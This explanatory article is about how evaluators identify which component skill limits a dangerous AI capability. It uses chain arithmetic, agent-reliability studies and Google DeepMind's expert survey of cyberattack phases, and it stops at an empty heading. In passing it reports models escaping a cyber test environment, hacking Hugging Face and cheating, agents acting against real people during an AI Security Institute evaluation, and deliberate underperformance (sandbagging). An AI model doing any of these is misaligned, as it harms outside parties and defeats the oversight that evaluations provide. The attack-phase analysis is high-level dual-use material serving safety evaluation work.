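# Finding which component skill limits a dangerous AI capability

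## What a composite dangerous capability is and what counts as its bottleneck

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system could help a person cause severe harm, or cause it without human help. They typically concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, attacks on computer networks, and AI systems that do AI research on their own. These abilities seldom consist of a single skill. Someone who attacks a company's network has to gather information about it, find a weakness, get in and then move from one machine to the next, and a person can be good at one of these steps and bad at another. A composite capability is an ability that needs several distinct skills together, and each skill or step within it is a component. End-to-end success means completing the whole chain of steps. A bottleneck, loosely, is a component that limits the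 whole capability.

Companies that develop the most capable models (frontier models) run many of these tests themselves, usually through a team separate from the one that built the model. Anthropic has also recently given the outside evaluators METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models, as Johnson reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). In China, Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers similar tests. Governments also test models, including the UK through its AI Security Institute (AISI). The American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, requested public comment on a draft in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is how much better people do with an AI system than with the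 resources they already have. The White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities in August 2026, as Stanciuc reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026), but had not published the text by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Not every model goes through the full procedure. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, described common practice in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (April 2025). According to the report, developers usually skip models that they expect to score well below the frontier on general reasoning tests. Some also skip models trained with less than a set amount of computation, with exceptions for specialised models such as those trained mainly on biological sequences.

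The results of these evaluations affect whether a company releases a model, with what safeguards, and whether it continues training it. Several large developers have published safety frameworks with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company's own policy requires stronger safeguards or a new decision. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, write that companies and governments base highly consequential release decisions partly on such evaluations. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it was delaying a release by six weeks and limiting its employees' use of the model. Johnson reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the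 company's filters against misuse did not yet meet the standard that more capable models require. A company in that position can aim its safeguards better if it knows which obstacle the model removes, so it has reason to want more than a pass or fail result.

### What an overall result leaves open

The simplest instrument is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks that yields comparable scores for different models. Some benchmarks test only knowledge. Others require an AI agent, a model that can use software tools to run a command, see the result and choose its next step. Testers of hacking ability often use capture-the-flag exercises, self-contained security puzzles in an isolated environment where the solver typically must retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. A cyber range is a larger environment, a simulated computer network for practising attack and defence, and an agent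 has to link many actions to get through it. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) observe in *AgentCyberRange* that existing public benchmarks measure important but isolated skills, and that researchers have had limited access to open ranges with several machines.

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on a simulated attack on a corporate network. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 14 hours. The best single run completed 22 steps.

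That counts as a failure overall, but it could have quite different causes. The agent may lack one skill that the remaining steps require. It may have every skill but be slightly unreliable at each, so that mistakes accumulate over a long sequence. Or it may have used up its allowance of tokens (the fragments of text in which a model reads and writes). When AISI raised the allowance from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59%. If one skill is missing, a new tool or the next model might supply it and end-to-end success could jump, whereas general unreliability would more likely decline gradually.

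Some failures have little to do with ability. A model may refuse the task, or the testers may have given it poor instructions or tools. It may also underperform deliberately, which evaluators call sandbagging.

A success is no easier to interpret. When a new model completes a chain on which its predecessor failed, the two usually differ in many abilities, and the result does not show which difference mattered. It may not even show that the model used the skills the testers had in mind. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes a case that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat. A high score on that evaluation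 would have been evidence of considerable hacking ability, but not of the ability to solve the problems on the test.

Testing components one at a time does not establish which one is the bottleneck either. CSIS compares two biology studies. In one, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol compared with people who had only the internet. The other, a laboratory trial with 153 participants, found no significant effect of AI on completing a multistage sequence of work. This suggests that help with writing the protocol did not remove whatever held people back in the laboratory, but a comparison across two separate studies cannot establish this.

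### Three senses of "bottleneck"

People use "bottleneck" to mean different things, and the differences matter when trying to measure one. The weakest step is the component with the lowest success rate. The most resource-intensive step is the component that takes the largest share of time, money or expertise. The limiting step is the component whose feasible improvement would raise end-to-end success the most. Sometimes one component is all three, but the example of a birthday cake sent by post shows how they can be different components.

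Suppose that someone bakes and ices cakes at home and posts them to relatives on an island. The baking and icing take four hours and never go wrong. Packing takes ten minutes, and 60 cakes in 100 survive the journey whole. The island's only postal service delivers on the right day half the time, whatever state the cake is in. Of 100 cakes, then, 30 arrive both whole and on the day. For each step the sender has one realistic improvement:

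| Step | Works, per 100 cakes | Sender's time | Realistic improvement | Cakes whole and on time after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baking and icing | 100 | 4 hours | Shop-bought sponge and icing, which save 3 hours | 30 |
| Packing | 60 | 10 minutes | A sturdier box, which protects 90 in 100 | 45 |
| Delivery on the day | 50 | 10 minutes | Priority postage, which gets 60 in 100 there on time | 36 |

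Packing is the limiting step, although delivery is the weakest step and baking and icing cost the most. Delivery fails more often than packing, but the sender can do less about it, which is why the definition of the limiting step includes the word "feasible". The limiting step can also change. Once the sender has bought the better box, improving the postage brings the largest remaining gain.

Buying the sponge doesn't raise the share of cakes that arrive, but the step that takes the most time still matters. A sender who saves three hours can post more cakes in a week, so more will arrive in total. The time and money each attempt takes determine how many attempts somebody can make, and the success rate determines what fraction of them succeed. Companies worry about both. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's policy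 has a threshold for a model that "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". "Scaling" there refers to the volume of attempts and the time and money they take at least as much as to the odds that any one succeeds. When the Frontier Model Forum advises developers to find the steps that pose the most significant obstacles to malicious actors, it could mean any of the three.

The AISI range shows the same divergence in real data. The agent completed 22 of 32 steps, which is more than two thirds of the chain by count but less than half by effort, because AISI estimates that those steps would take an expert roughly 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole chain. Counting steps therefore makes the agent look closer to finishing than counting expert hours does.

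Which component is the bottleneck also depends on who is attempting the chain. A professional baker might need one hour instead of four, and a cousin who lives on the island does not need the post. CSIS uses the image of a ladder on which every actor already has some rungs, such as money, expertise, materials, staff or access, and AI can add some of the missing ones. A model that explains a procedure well may therefore give little help to a novice without a laboratory but a lot to an organisation that has one. On this account, an impressive skill becomes a dangerous capability only when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible route to harm.

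Evaluators work from a threat model, which states who might cause which harm, by what route and with what resources. Without one, they can't connect a test score to the steps that lead to harm. In its own tests, for example, Shanghai AI Lab could not rule out that most of its models belonged in the "yellow zone" for biological and chemical risk, and wrote that any further claim would require detailed threat modelling and deeper assessment.

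### The Frontier Model Forum's three kinds of assessment

The Forum's April 2025 report sorts developers' assessments into three kinds, which differ in how much of a harmful chain they test and in what the tester has to assume.

A *relative capability assessment* compares a new model with one that evaluators have already examined. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than a model the developer judged safe enough to release, the developer infers that the new one is safe enough too. A similar score can also suffice if particular safeguards made the older model safe and the new model will have them. The tests are mostly automatic and take days. The developer doesn't need to know which component limits the chain, but the inference depends on whether the earlier judgement was sound and whether benchmark scores rise and fall with the abilities that matter for harm. A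 model with an unremarkable overall score and one new, narrow strength could be wrongly judged safe. The Frontier Model Forum therefore wants experts to look separately at qualitatively new abilities, such as operating a computer, even in a model that does worse on the usual benchmarks.

A *bottleneck assessment* tests a model for one ability whose absence, experts believe, keeps an actor from causing severe harm. The Frontier Model Forum's example is practical laboratory skill. If experts think that novices fail at a biological attack because they lack that skill, evaluators test whether a model can make up for the lack. If it cannot, the developer concludes that the obstacle would remain even if everyone had the model. Because the ability is treated as necessary for the harm, a model's failure to provide it can be enough to clear the model. If a model gets past every obstacle that the experts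 named, the developer has grounds for precautionary safeguards or further tests, but not proof that the model is dangerous.

All of this depends on the experts having picked a component that nobody can do without. The weakest step, or the one that takes the most effort, may not be essential. In the cake example, icing takes up much of the sender's time, but a person who cannot ice can still post a plain cake. An expert who has spent years acquiring a difficult skill may well name it as the bottleneck, and be right about how much effort it takes, even though others reach the same end without it.

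The evaluator must also decide what level of performance counts as removing the obstacle. The Frontier Model Forum proposes human expert performance as a natural benchmark. By that standard, a novice who performs well below experts even with the model's help has not overcome the obstacle. The Forum acknowledges that this assumes risk becomes unacceptable only as ability approaches expert level. Testers can rule out a dangerous capability only if they draw out as much of the model's ability as a real misuser could, and some developers keep versions of their models with fewer refusals for this testing.

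In 2026, the Frontier Model Forum listed five abilities that bottleneck assessments for cyberattacks should cover. Most are recognisable components, such as planning an attack or discovering a zero-day vulnerability (a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about). The last, carrying out an entire attack on a well-defended target autonomously, is the composite capability itself. The Forum evidently applies its categories more loosely than it defines them, and it acknowledged in 2025 that the line between bottleneck assessments and its remaining kind of assessment is not always precise.

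That kind is the *threat simulation*, a safe imitation of a large part of a harmful scenario, run from end to end. Evaluators might ask novices to carry out a harmless version of a core sequence of steps, and compare how often they succeed with and without a model. For autonomous systems, they might run an agent against test software to see whether it can put together a complete attack. Evaluators don't have to guess in advance which component is the bottleneck. If the model gives people little or no help with the sequence, the developer can treat the risk before safeguards as low, even if the model does well on narrow tasks. The Frontier Model Forum considers simulations the most direct measure widely available but also the most expensive, which is partly why it suggests trying the cheaper kinds first.

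Evaluators who test an imitation of the real task still have to assume that the harmless substitutes are about as hard as the real steps, that the segment they chose contains the real difficulty, and that they have enough participants to detect an effect. Greater realism helps with some of these problems but creates new dangers. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cyber evaluation in which the institute gave agents internet access because an attacker would have it. In a few runs, the agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and tightened the controls on internet access before resuming most of its work.

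In its simplest form, even a faithful simulation gives only two success rates for the whole chain, one with the model and one without it. If the two are equal, the evaluators do not know which step stopped the participants unless they also scored the individual steps.

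## How success rates on single steps combine

Suppose that a chain has three steps, that an attempt succeeds only if all three do, and that success at one step makes success at the others no more or less likely. The chance of completing the chain is then the product of the three success rates:

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃

A longer chain multiplies more success rates together. If three steps have rates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the whole chain succeeds 24% of the time. Raising one of the 0.9 rates to 1 increases that to 27%, while raising the 0.3 rate to 1 increases it to 81%.

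The overall success rate is the product of the steps' rates, so doubling any step's rate doubles the total. The weakest step matters more because its rate has the most room to improve. A rate of 0.3 can more than triple, but a rate of 0.9 can rise by only a ninth. That room helps only if someone can improve the weakest step.

*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) applies this arithmetic to the economy. It models production as a set of tasks in which a mistake at any one can ruin the product. The title refers to the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Kremer showed that in such an economy the most careful workers end up working together. For example, a pair of workers who each get their task right 90% of the time will make, on average, 81 good products out of 100, and a pair who each manage 50% will make 25 out of 100, for a total of 106. If the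 same four workers form two mixed pairs, each pair will make 45, for a total of 90. A careful worker adds more when paired with another careful worker, just as improving one step helps more when the other steps already work.

Because the rates multiply, help with one step adds more once another obstacle has been removed. A chain with rates of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3 succeeds 13.5% of the time, and help that raises the middle step to 0.9 adds 11 percentage points. If the 0.3 step has already risen to 0.9 for some other reason, the chain succeeds 40.5% of the time, the middle step becomes the limiting one, and the same help adds 32 points. An evaluator who tested the help under the first conditions would have measured only a third of its effect under the second. A reassuring test result can therefore go out of date without any change in the model, because a different tool or a user with better resources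 has removed the other obstacle.

### Long chains and sudden jumps

AISI's simulated corporate network had 32 steps. The table is for a hypothetical agent with the same success rate at every step. It shows the agent's chance of completing all 32 steps and the longest chain it could complete at least half the time.

| Success rate per step | Completes 32 steps | Longest chain with at least even odds |
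|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% | 3 steps |
| 90% | 3% | 6 steps |
| 95% | 19% | 13 steps |
| 99% | 72% | 68 steps |
| 99.9% | 97% | 692 steps |

No single step is the bottleneck in such a chain. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, perfecting one step raises the overall success rate only from 19% to 20%, while raising every step to 99% brings it to 72%. When per-step success is already high, cutting the error rate to a tenth allows a chain about ten times as long at the same overall success rate.

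An evaluator who counted only completed chains would see almost no successes as the rate per step went from 80% to 90%, then a steep rise above 90%. At 80%, it would take more than a thousand runs on average to get one success, so some evaluators instead estimate how often agents would complete the whole task from how often they pass milestones, which are checkpoints within it.

The same pattern lies behind a dispute about abilities that seem to appear suddenly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it couldn't have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the suddenness often comes from the scoring. If an answer counts only when all *L*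 of its tokens are right, accuracy is roughly the success rate per token raised to the power *L*, so a smooth improvement in that rate looks like a jump in accuracy.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four sizes of GPT-3, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. Performance on the longer answers rose abruptly with model size under all-or-nothing scoring, but smoothly when they scored the same outputs by how many tokens were wrong. With more test questions, even small models that had seemed incapable did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the abilities that others had labelled emergent appeared under two scoring rules, each of which gives an answer either full marks or none. The researchers conceded that errors on different tokens are not really independent, but treating them as independent reproduced the shape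 of the published curves.

The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that scoring accounts for some reported jumps, but that researchers have also observed sharp transitions in continuous measures and inside models during training. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports abrupt rises in the probability that a model gives to the correct token, at points in training that vary randomly. According to Bengio and colleagues, researchers still disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are. A sudden rise in end-to-end success could therefore reflect slow improvement across many steps or abrupt improvement in one skill. To tell these apart, an evaluator needs scores for the individual steps, preferably ones that give partial credit.

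### Does the rate of failure stay constant?

The table assumes that every step is equally risky. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that this is roughly true of realistic work. His data came from METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which covers 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering, and measures each task's length by how long it takes a human. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

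Ord proposed that each agent has a constant chance of failing for every minute a task would take a human. Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes a one-day task half the time completes a two-day task a quarter of the time. He took this model's fit with METR's data as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them can make the whole task fail, and that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes.

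On this account, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be about a third of its 50% horizon. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Across models, however, METR found that the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, rather than the predicted three. Ord acknowledged that he had compared the curves without a formal statistical test.

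In February 2026, Ord withdrew the hypothesis that an agent's failure rate stays constant during a task. His *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* cites a new analysis of the METR data that allowed the rate to change and found that it declined for every model. If the rate does decline, agents do better on very long tasks than a constant rate implies, and worse on short ones. Two curves that fit the data about equally well gave estimates that differed by a factor of 20 for the task length at which agents succeed 99% of the time, so Ord considers the task lengths at which agents are highly reliable deeply uncertain.

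The new conclusion may not follow either. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that we can't tell from a curve of success against task length whether failure becomes less likely within a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same curve. Suppose an agent gets through an hour of work 90% of the time on easy tasks and 30% of the time on hard ones, and half the tasks of every length are easy. It completes 60% of one-hour tasks. With a single constant failure rate, it would complete 36% of two-hour tasks, but it completes 45%, the average of 81% and 9%. The failure rate seems to fall during a task, although it is constant for both easy and hard tasks. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

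Zhao learned more by looking at how often two runs of the same task both succeed. In METR's data, no model showed clear evidence of a declining failure rate. For the five strongest models in the earlier of two data releases, the evidence suggested a rising rate. In the later release, the result depended on whether METR had timed the human work or estimated how long it took. These findings rest on assumptions that can't be checked against the data, and an apparent rise could also mean that long tasks are harder for agents, minute for minute, than short ones.

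A controlled experiment avoids that ambiguity by making every step equally hard. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. In each turn, a model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, which required no planning or outside knowledge. Most models got the first step right almost every time, but by the 15th turn even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per step would have remained error-free in more than half of its runs through the 68th turn.

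Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy per step fell as the task went on. To find out why, they altered the record of the model's own earlier answers. The more errors they inserted, the more mistakes the model made at turn 100, an effect they call self-conditioning. Larger models handled a long record better, but errors in it still made them less accurate. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show the effect. GPT-5 could handle 2,176 words in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, against 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. These results are for 2025 models on an artificial task, and the researchers call success on it necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

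Models were also much more accurate at looking numbers up, or at adding them, than at doing both together. An evaluator who tested the two skills separately would have overestimated accuracy on the combined task. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of research on agents' failures, describes a broader version of this pattern, in which agents that make most individual tool calls correctly often fail the whole task.

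The weak component can be whatever connects the steps, such as a running count. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), extra text in a long, easy task badly disrupted a model's running count but had a much smaller effect on how it processed each item. When the experimenters stated the correct count before every message, the counting errors disappeared. An earlier scoring scheme had partly hidden the difference between the two effects because it put each error into only one category.

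The success rate per step can change during a run even when the product rule fits the results well. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine mostly small or older models on four kinds of task and found that constant-rate decay described 28 of the 36 model-task combinations better than the alternatives. Yet in the long runs, average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last.

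### When outcomes are correlated

The total success rate depends on each step's rate and on whether the same attempts succeed at each step. Two steps at 50% give 25% if they are independent, but 50% if every attempt that passes the first also passes the second. In the chain with rates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the total is 24% if the steps are independent, but 30% if every attempt that passes the weak step also passes the others. In the second case, perfecting a strong step would not raise the total.

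Attempts tend to succeed or fail together. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, an agent either always succeeded at a task or always failed. If the runs were independent, this would happen in about 60% of sets. For *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) built simulated web services and tested 19 models on single subtasks and on chains of up to 20. From the single-subtask rates, the product rule predicted that models would complete 41% of the longest chains, but they completed 74%. Part of the gap is an artefact of the grading, which skipped some intermediate results in chains that it counted in single subtasks. Wan and colleagues think correlation probably explains some of the rest, since a model that copes with the early parts of a simulated service tends to cope with the later parts.

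Multiplying the success rates of single steps can also overestimate success on the whole task. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, recommend using the product as a baseline for judging real performance. An agent that makes each of four repairs 80% of the time should complete all four 41% of the time. If it completes all four only 10% of the time, something about doing them in sequence has made the work harder, though the gap does not show what. They cite the ChainSWE benchmark, in which agents fixed 58.9% of software bugs when they started each fix from correct code, but 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes.

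Evaluators can avoid the independence assumption by measuring each step only among attempts that completed the steps before it. The product of these conditional rates equals the end-to-end rate exactly, as long as the chain has one fixed path. But few attempts reach the late steps, so their estimates are the least certain. Peng and colleagues warn that the step where performance drops may not be where the problem began.

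### Recovery and retries

Two studies of agents' mistakes support this warning. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The mistake typically occurred about 18% of the way through a run, long before the failure became visible. In 72% of the runs, the agents later came across evidence that contradicted the mistake, but in most of those runs none of them acted on it. Counting the steps at which runs visibly failed would have identified the wrong components as the cause.

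*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science. Agents still completed the task in 30.5% of runs after a first mistake, whereas under the simple product rule any mistake means failure. But one wrong step made the next roughly 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong, so errors clustered. Recovery depended heavily on the setting. Software agents often missed their own mistakes but recovered because the environment gave them detailed feedback, while agents operating a computer noticed more of their mistakes but stayed stuck.

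Retries have a larger effect. If an agent can recognise a failure and try again, with independent outcomes, *r* attempts turn a success rate of *p* into 1 − (1 − *p*)^*r*. Eight attempts turn 0.3 into 0.94. If the two steps at 0.9 allow only one attempt each, the three-step chain then succeeds 76% of the time, and each of those steps limits it more than the formerly weak one. The step with the lowest first-try success rate may therefore matter little to anyone who can easily repeat it.

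Kremer's model assumes that several low-skill workers cannot replace one high-skill worker, as the encyclopedia entry *O-Ring Theory* explains. But repeated attempts by an unreliable agent can sometimes replace the work of a more skilled one. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) describes a chain of 196 dependent tool calls in which repeated sampling made the individual calculations reliable.

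Retries do little for an agent that lacks the skill altogether, and some failures leave no chance to try again. Time and money also limit retries, and *Grounded Scaling* (2026) points out that a fixed budget of retries leaves fewer for each step as the chain grows. The models that Wan and colleagues tested looked almost equally capable when one success in five tries was enough, with scores between 85% and 92%. When all five tries had to succeed, the scores ranged from 42% to 86%. Which score is relevant depends on the consequences of a failed attempt for the person making it.

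### Other routes and substitute skills

The product rule also assumes that every step is necessary, but a component can have a very low success rate without limiting anyone if people can bypass it. If an alternative to the 0.3 step works 60% of the time, someone who uses it completes the three-step chain 49% of the time. Someone who can try both routes, with independent outcomes, completes the chain 58% of the time.

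Skills can also replace one another within a step. A person with a poor memory can keep good notes, and an agent that writes unreliable code may test it thoroughly enough to catch the errors. In the economic model of *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*, the weakest input holds back production when inputs complement one another, but the best performers dominate when one input can easily replace another. Psychometric models let a strong skill make up for a missing one if they add skills together, but not if they multiply them. An evaluator who multiplies the success rates of two skills when either would have been enough will underestimate the combined success rate.

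## Choosing the components from attack records and expert estimates

The arithmetic of chains requires a list of steps, which evaluators have to draw up before they test anything. If they leave out a component, it will never show up as the bottleneck. For cyberattacks, they can start from descriptions that network defenders already use. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers often base their threat models on the cyber kill chain, which divides an attack into seven phases, or on MITRE ATT&CK, a much longer catalogue of attackers' observed behaviour.

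These frameworks describe what attackers do, but they don't show which phase is hard. In March 2025, Google DeepMind published a method for working that out.

### From attack records to a list of bottlenecks

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) argued in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* that existing tests of hacking ability covered some phases of an attack and neglected others, and that a high score gave defenders little idea of what to do about it. They thought the main danger was that AI would sharply reduce the time, money or skill needed for phases that used to be slow, expensive or beyond the reach of less skilled attackers. To track this, they proposed that evaluators keep a basket of typical attacks, much as statisticians use a basket of consumer goods to track inflation. Evaluators would update the basket as attackers change their habits, and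 estimate how much AI reduces the time, money and skill each phase requires.

Google's Threat Intelligence Group had catalogued more than 12,000 attempts, from more than 20 countries, to use AI in cyberattacks. The researchers analysed these records and other incident data, then chose seven types of attack for the basket, including phishing (deceptive messages), malware, denial of service and zero-day attacks. They gave priority to the types likely to do the most harm.

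They then looked for bottlenecks, which they defined as stages where an attacker faces significant hurdles and struggles to move on to the next. They considered the time, labour and specialist knowledge each stage requires and how hard it is to repeat on a large scale. A first list of candidates came from the security company Mandiant's detailed reconstructions of real attacks.

That first list does not narrow the choice of components much. For phishing, it consists of gathering information about the target, preparing the malicious content and sending it, which are the first three phases of the kill chain. For other attacks, it includes requirements that apply throughout, such as remaining anonymous.

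Attack records also contain little evidence about obstacles that stop most people, because those obstacles leave few attacks to record. Attackers who tried to use AI presumably did so where they expected the models of the time to help. The records are therefore better evidence of what attackers do now than of what they would do if an obstacle disappeared.

### The expert survey

To compare the phases, Rodriguez and colleagues selected thirteen attacks from 2010 onwards that had caused or could have caused exceptional harm. The attacks included the Stuxnet malware of 2010, the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, the WannaCry ransomware of 2017 and the 2017 theft of data from the credit agency Equifax.

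Ten offensive security specialists at Google each assessed two of the attacks. For every phase, they read a detailed description of what the attacker had done and achieved. They then estimated how many days a security expert of median skill at Google would need to repeat it without AI, and how much money the expert would need to spend on things such as hardware. The specialists gave ranges and rated their own confidence. They also estimated the minimum that a sophisticated attacker would need, so that the figures would not reproduce the original attackers' mistakes.

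Two specialists assessed each of seven attacks, then read each other's reasoning and could revise their estimates. One specialist assessed each of the other six, and a second commented anonymously.

The researchers converted days of work into dollars at a salary of $500,000 and calculated each phase's share of the total. They called a phase a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of an attack's resources.

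| Phase | What the attacker does | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Gathers information about the target | 7 | 19.20% | $44,800 |
| Weaponization | Prepares the tools for the attack | 9 | 35.94% | $206,700 |
| Delivery | Gets them to the target | 4 | 8.30% | $15,800 |
| Exploitation | Uses a flaw to gain entry | 4 | 9.82% | $19,300 |
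| Installation | Secures a lasting foothold | 2 | 3.20% | $8,300 |
| Command and control | Sets up a channel for directing the intrusion | 3 | 6.40% | $17,300 |
| Actions on objectives | Steals, spies or destroys | 5 | 17.60% | $525,000 |

Weaponization took by far the largest share. At the assumed salary, its average cost equals about five months of one expert's work, compared with about one month for reconnaissance. The shares must be averages over all thirteen attacks, not only those in which a given phase was a bottleneck, because they add up to roughly 100% and four of them are below 10%.

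In dollars, however, the last phase was the most expensive on average. That result comes almost entirely from SolarWinds, an espionage campaign discovered in 2020 that reached its victims through a software supplier. Without SolarWinds, the average cost of the last phase drops from $525,000 to $16,500, and its average share from 17.6% to 11%. The two shares imply that this phase took about 97% of the estimated resources for SolarWinds. An evaluator who went by average share would concentrate on weaponization, while one who went by average cost would, because of this one case, concentrate on what attackers do once they are inside a network.

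Averages over such different attacks may not describe any of them well. In the major data breaches, for example, the bottlenecks were spread more evenly across the phases than in the other attacks.

### What the cost estimates can establish

The 10% rule is lenient. If an attack's seven phases all took the same effort, each would account for 14% and all seven would count as bottlenecks. In the survey, the rule picked out 34 of 91 phases, or between two and three per attack. Its results also depend on how the framework divides an attack into phases. If the framework split weaponization, the phase that consumes the most resources, into four equal parts, each would average just under 9% and could fall below the threshold. The rule is a reasonable way to exclude phases that take little effort from a testing programme, but it doesn't identify the one component that limits the rest.

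The panel was small, and all its members worked for one company. Only one or two people assessed each attack, so a single misjudgement could distort an average as much as SolarWinds did. Reading a colleague's reasoning helps people catch mistakes but makes their estimates less independent, so agreement afterwards is weaker evidence that the estimates are right.

The estimates are comparable because they all assume a median Google expert, but that assumption suits only some threat models. A novice might be unable to complete a phase however many days they had, and readers can't tell that from an estimate of an expert's working time. An established group may already own the tools that the imagined expert would spend months preparing. The specialists also estimated the time needed to repeat a known attack from a detailed description. The original attackers had to choose an approach and abandon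 the ones that failed, so the survey probably understates the time needed for phases where the hard part is working out what to do.

Cost is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. Rodriguez and colleagues define a bottleneck as a stage that attackers struggle to get past, which is close to the weakest step, but their survey identifies the step that uses the most resources. Delivery accounts for only 8% of the resources, yet it may often fail because its success depends partly on what the victim does. A phase that takes months may be quite reliable for someone who can pay for the time. The specialists estimated the cost of attacks that had actually happened, so their figures don't show how often attackers fail at each phase. Risk models that multiply probabilities along an attack would need those failure rates.

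Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a similar exercise on more than ten of the most harmful attacks of the previous fifteen years, again with one or two experts per attack. This time Google also estimated what proportion of each phase AI could foreseeably automate. For example, if AI could take over a quarter of a phase that accounts for 36% of an attack's cost, and three quarters of one that accounts for 19%, the attacker would save more on the second phase (14% of the total cost) than on the first (9%). This estimate comes closer to identifying the limiting step, but it concerns the cost of an attack rather than its chance of success, and it adds a forecast about AI to the uncertainty about cost.

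### Testing a model on the chosen skills

With the bottlenecks identified, Rodriguez and colleagues selected 50 capture-the-flag challenges from the unpublished library of Pattern Labs, a company that makes security tests. Each challenge required at least one bottleneck skill. Some took place on a single machine, and others in small simulated networks. The researchers gave the challenges to Gemini 2.0 Flash, then an experimental model, and allowed it 30 commands per challenge.

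The model solved 11 of the 50: both of the trivial challenges, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 of medium difficulty and 1 of 12 hard ones. (The paper's introduction gives a total of 12, with no hard challenge among them.) The results by skill group were as follows:

| Skill group | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Operational security (avoiding detection and identification) | 40% |
| Malware development | 30% |
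| Information gathering and reconnaissance | 11.11% |
| Vulnerability exploitation | 6.25% |

These percentages match 6 of 15 challenges, 3 of 10, 1 of 9 and 1 of 16, which add up to 11 of 50. If those are the actual counts, the model solved one challenge in each of the two lowest groups, so the difference between their success rates means very little. The difficulty of the challenges could also explain part of the pattern, since a group with more easy challenges would have a higher success rate even if the model were no better at that skill.

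Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the model did better at operational security because those challenges depended less on long sequences of perfectly written commands. On other challenges, it often made small syntax errors, fell back on generic strategies or got stuck trying minor variations of the same idea. These weaknesses are not specific to any phase of an attack, so someone looking only at the scores for each phase might conclude that the model lacked several separate skills, when one general weakness was lowering many of the scores.

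The researchers concluded that the model could neither carry out a whole attack nor help significantly with a high-impact one. But they warned that other evaluators were neglecting the ability to avoid detection and keep access to a network, where they saw substantial potential for AI. They placed these skills mainly in the installation and command-and-control phases, which together accounted for less than 10% of the resources in their survey. The survey's estimates therefore don't support the warning, though it may still be right, since a step can be essential even if it takes an expert few resources.

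These scores no longer describe current AI. By November 2025, about eight months after Google DeepMind published the framework, Gemini 3 Pro had solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in the first version of a benchmark that Google based on the framework. Those challenges were then almost useless for telling whether a newer model was better. The model solved none of the 13 challenges in the second version from start to finish. Google judged that it had reached an early-warning level for cyberattacks, but not the capability threshold.

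### Working backwards from the outcome

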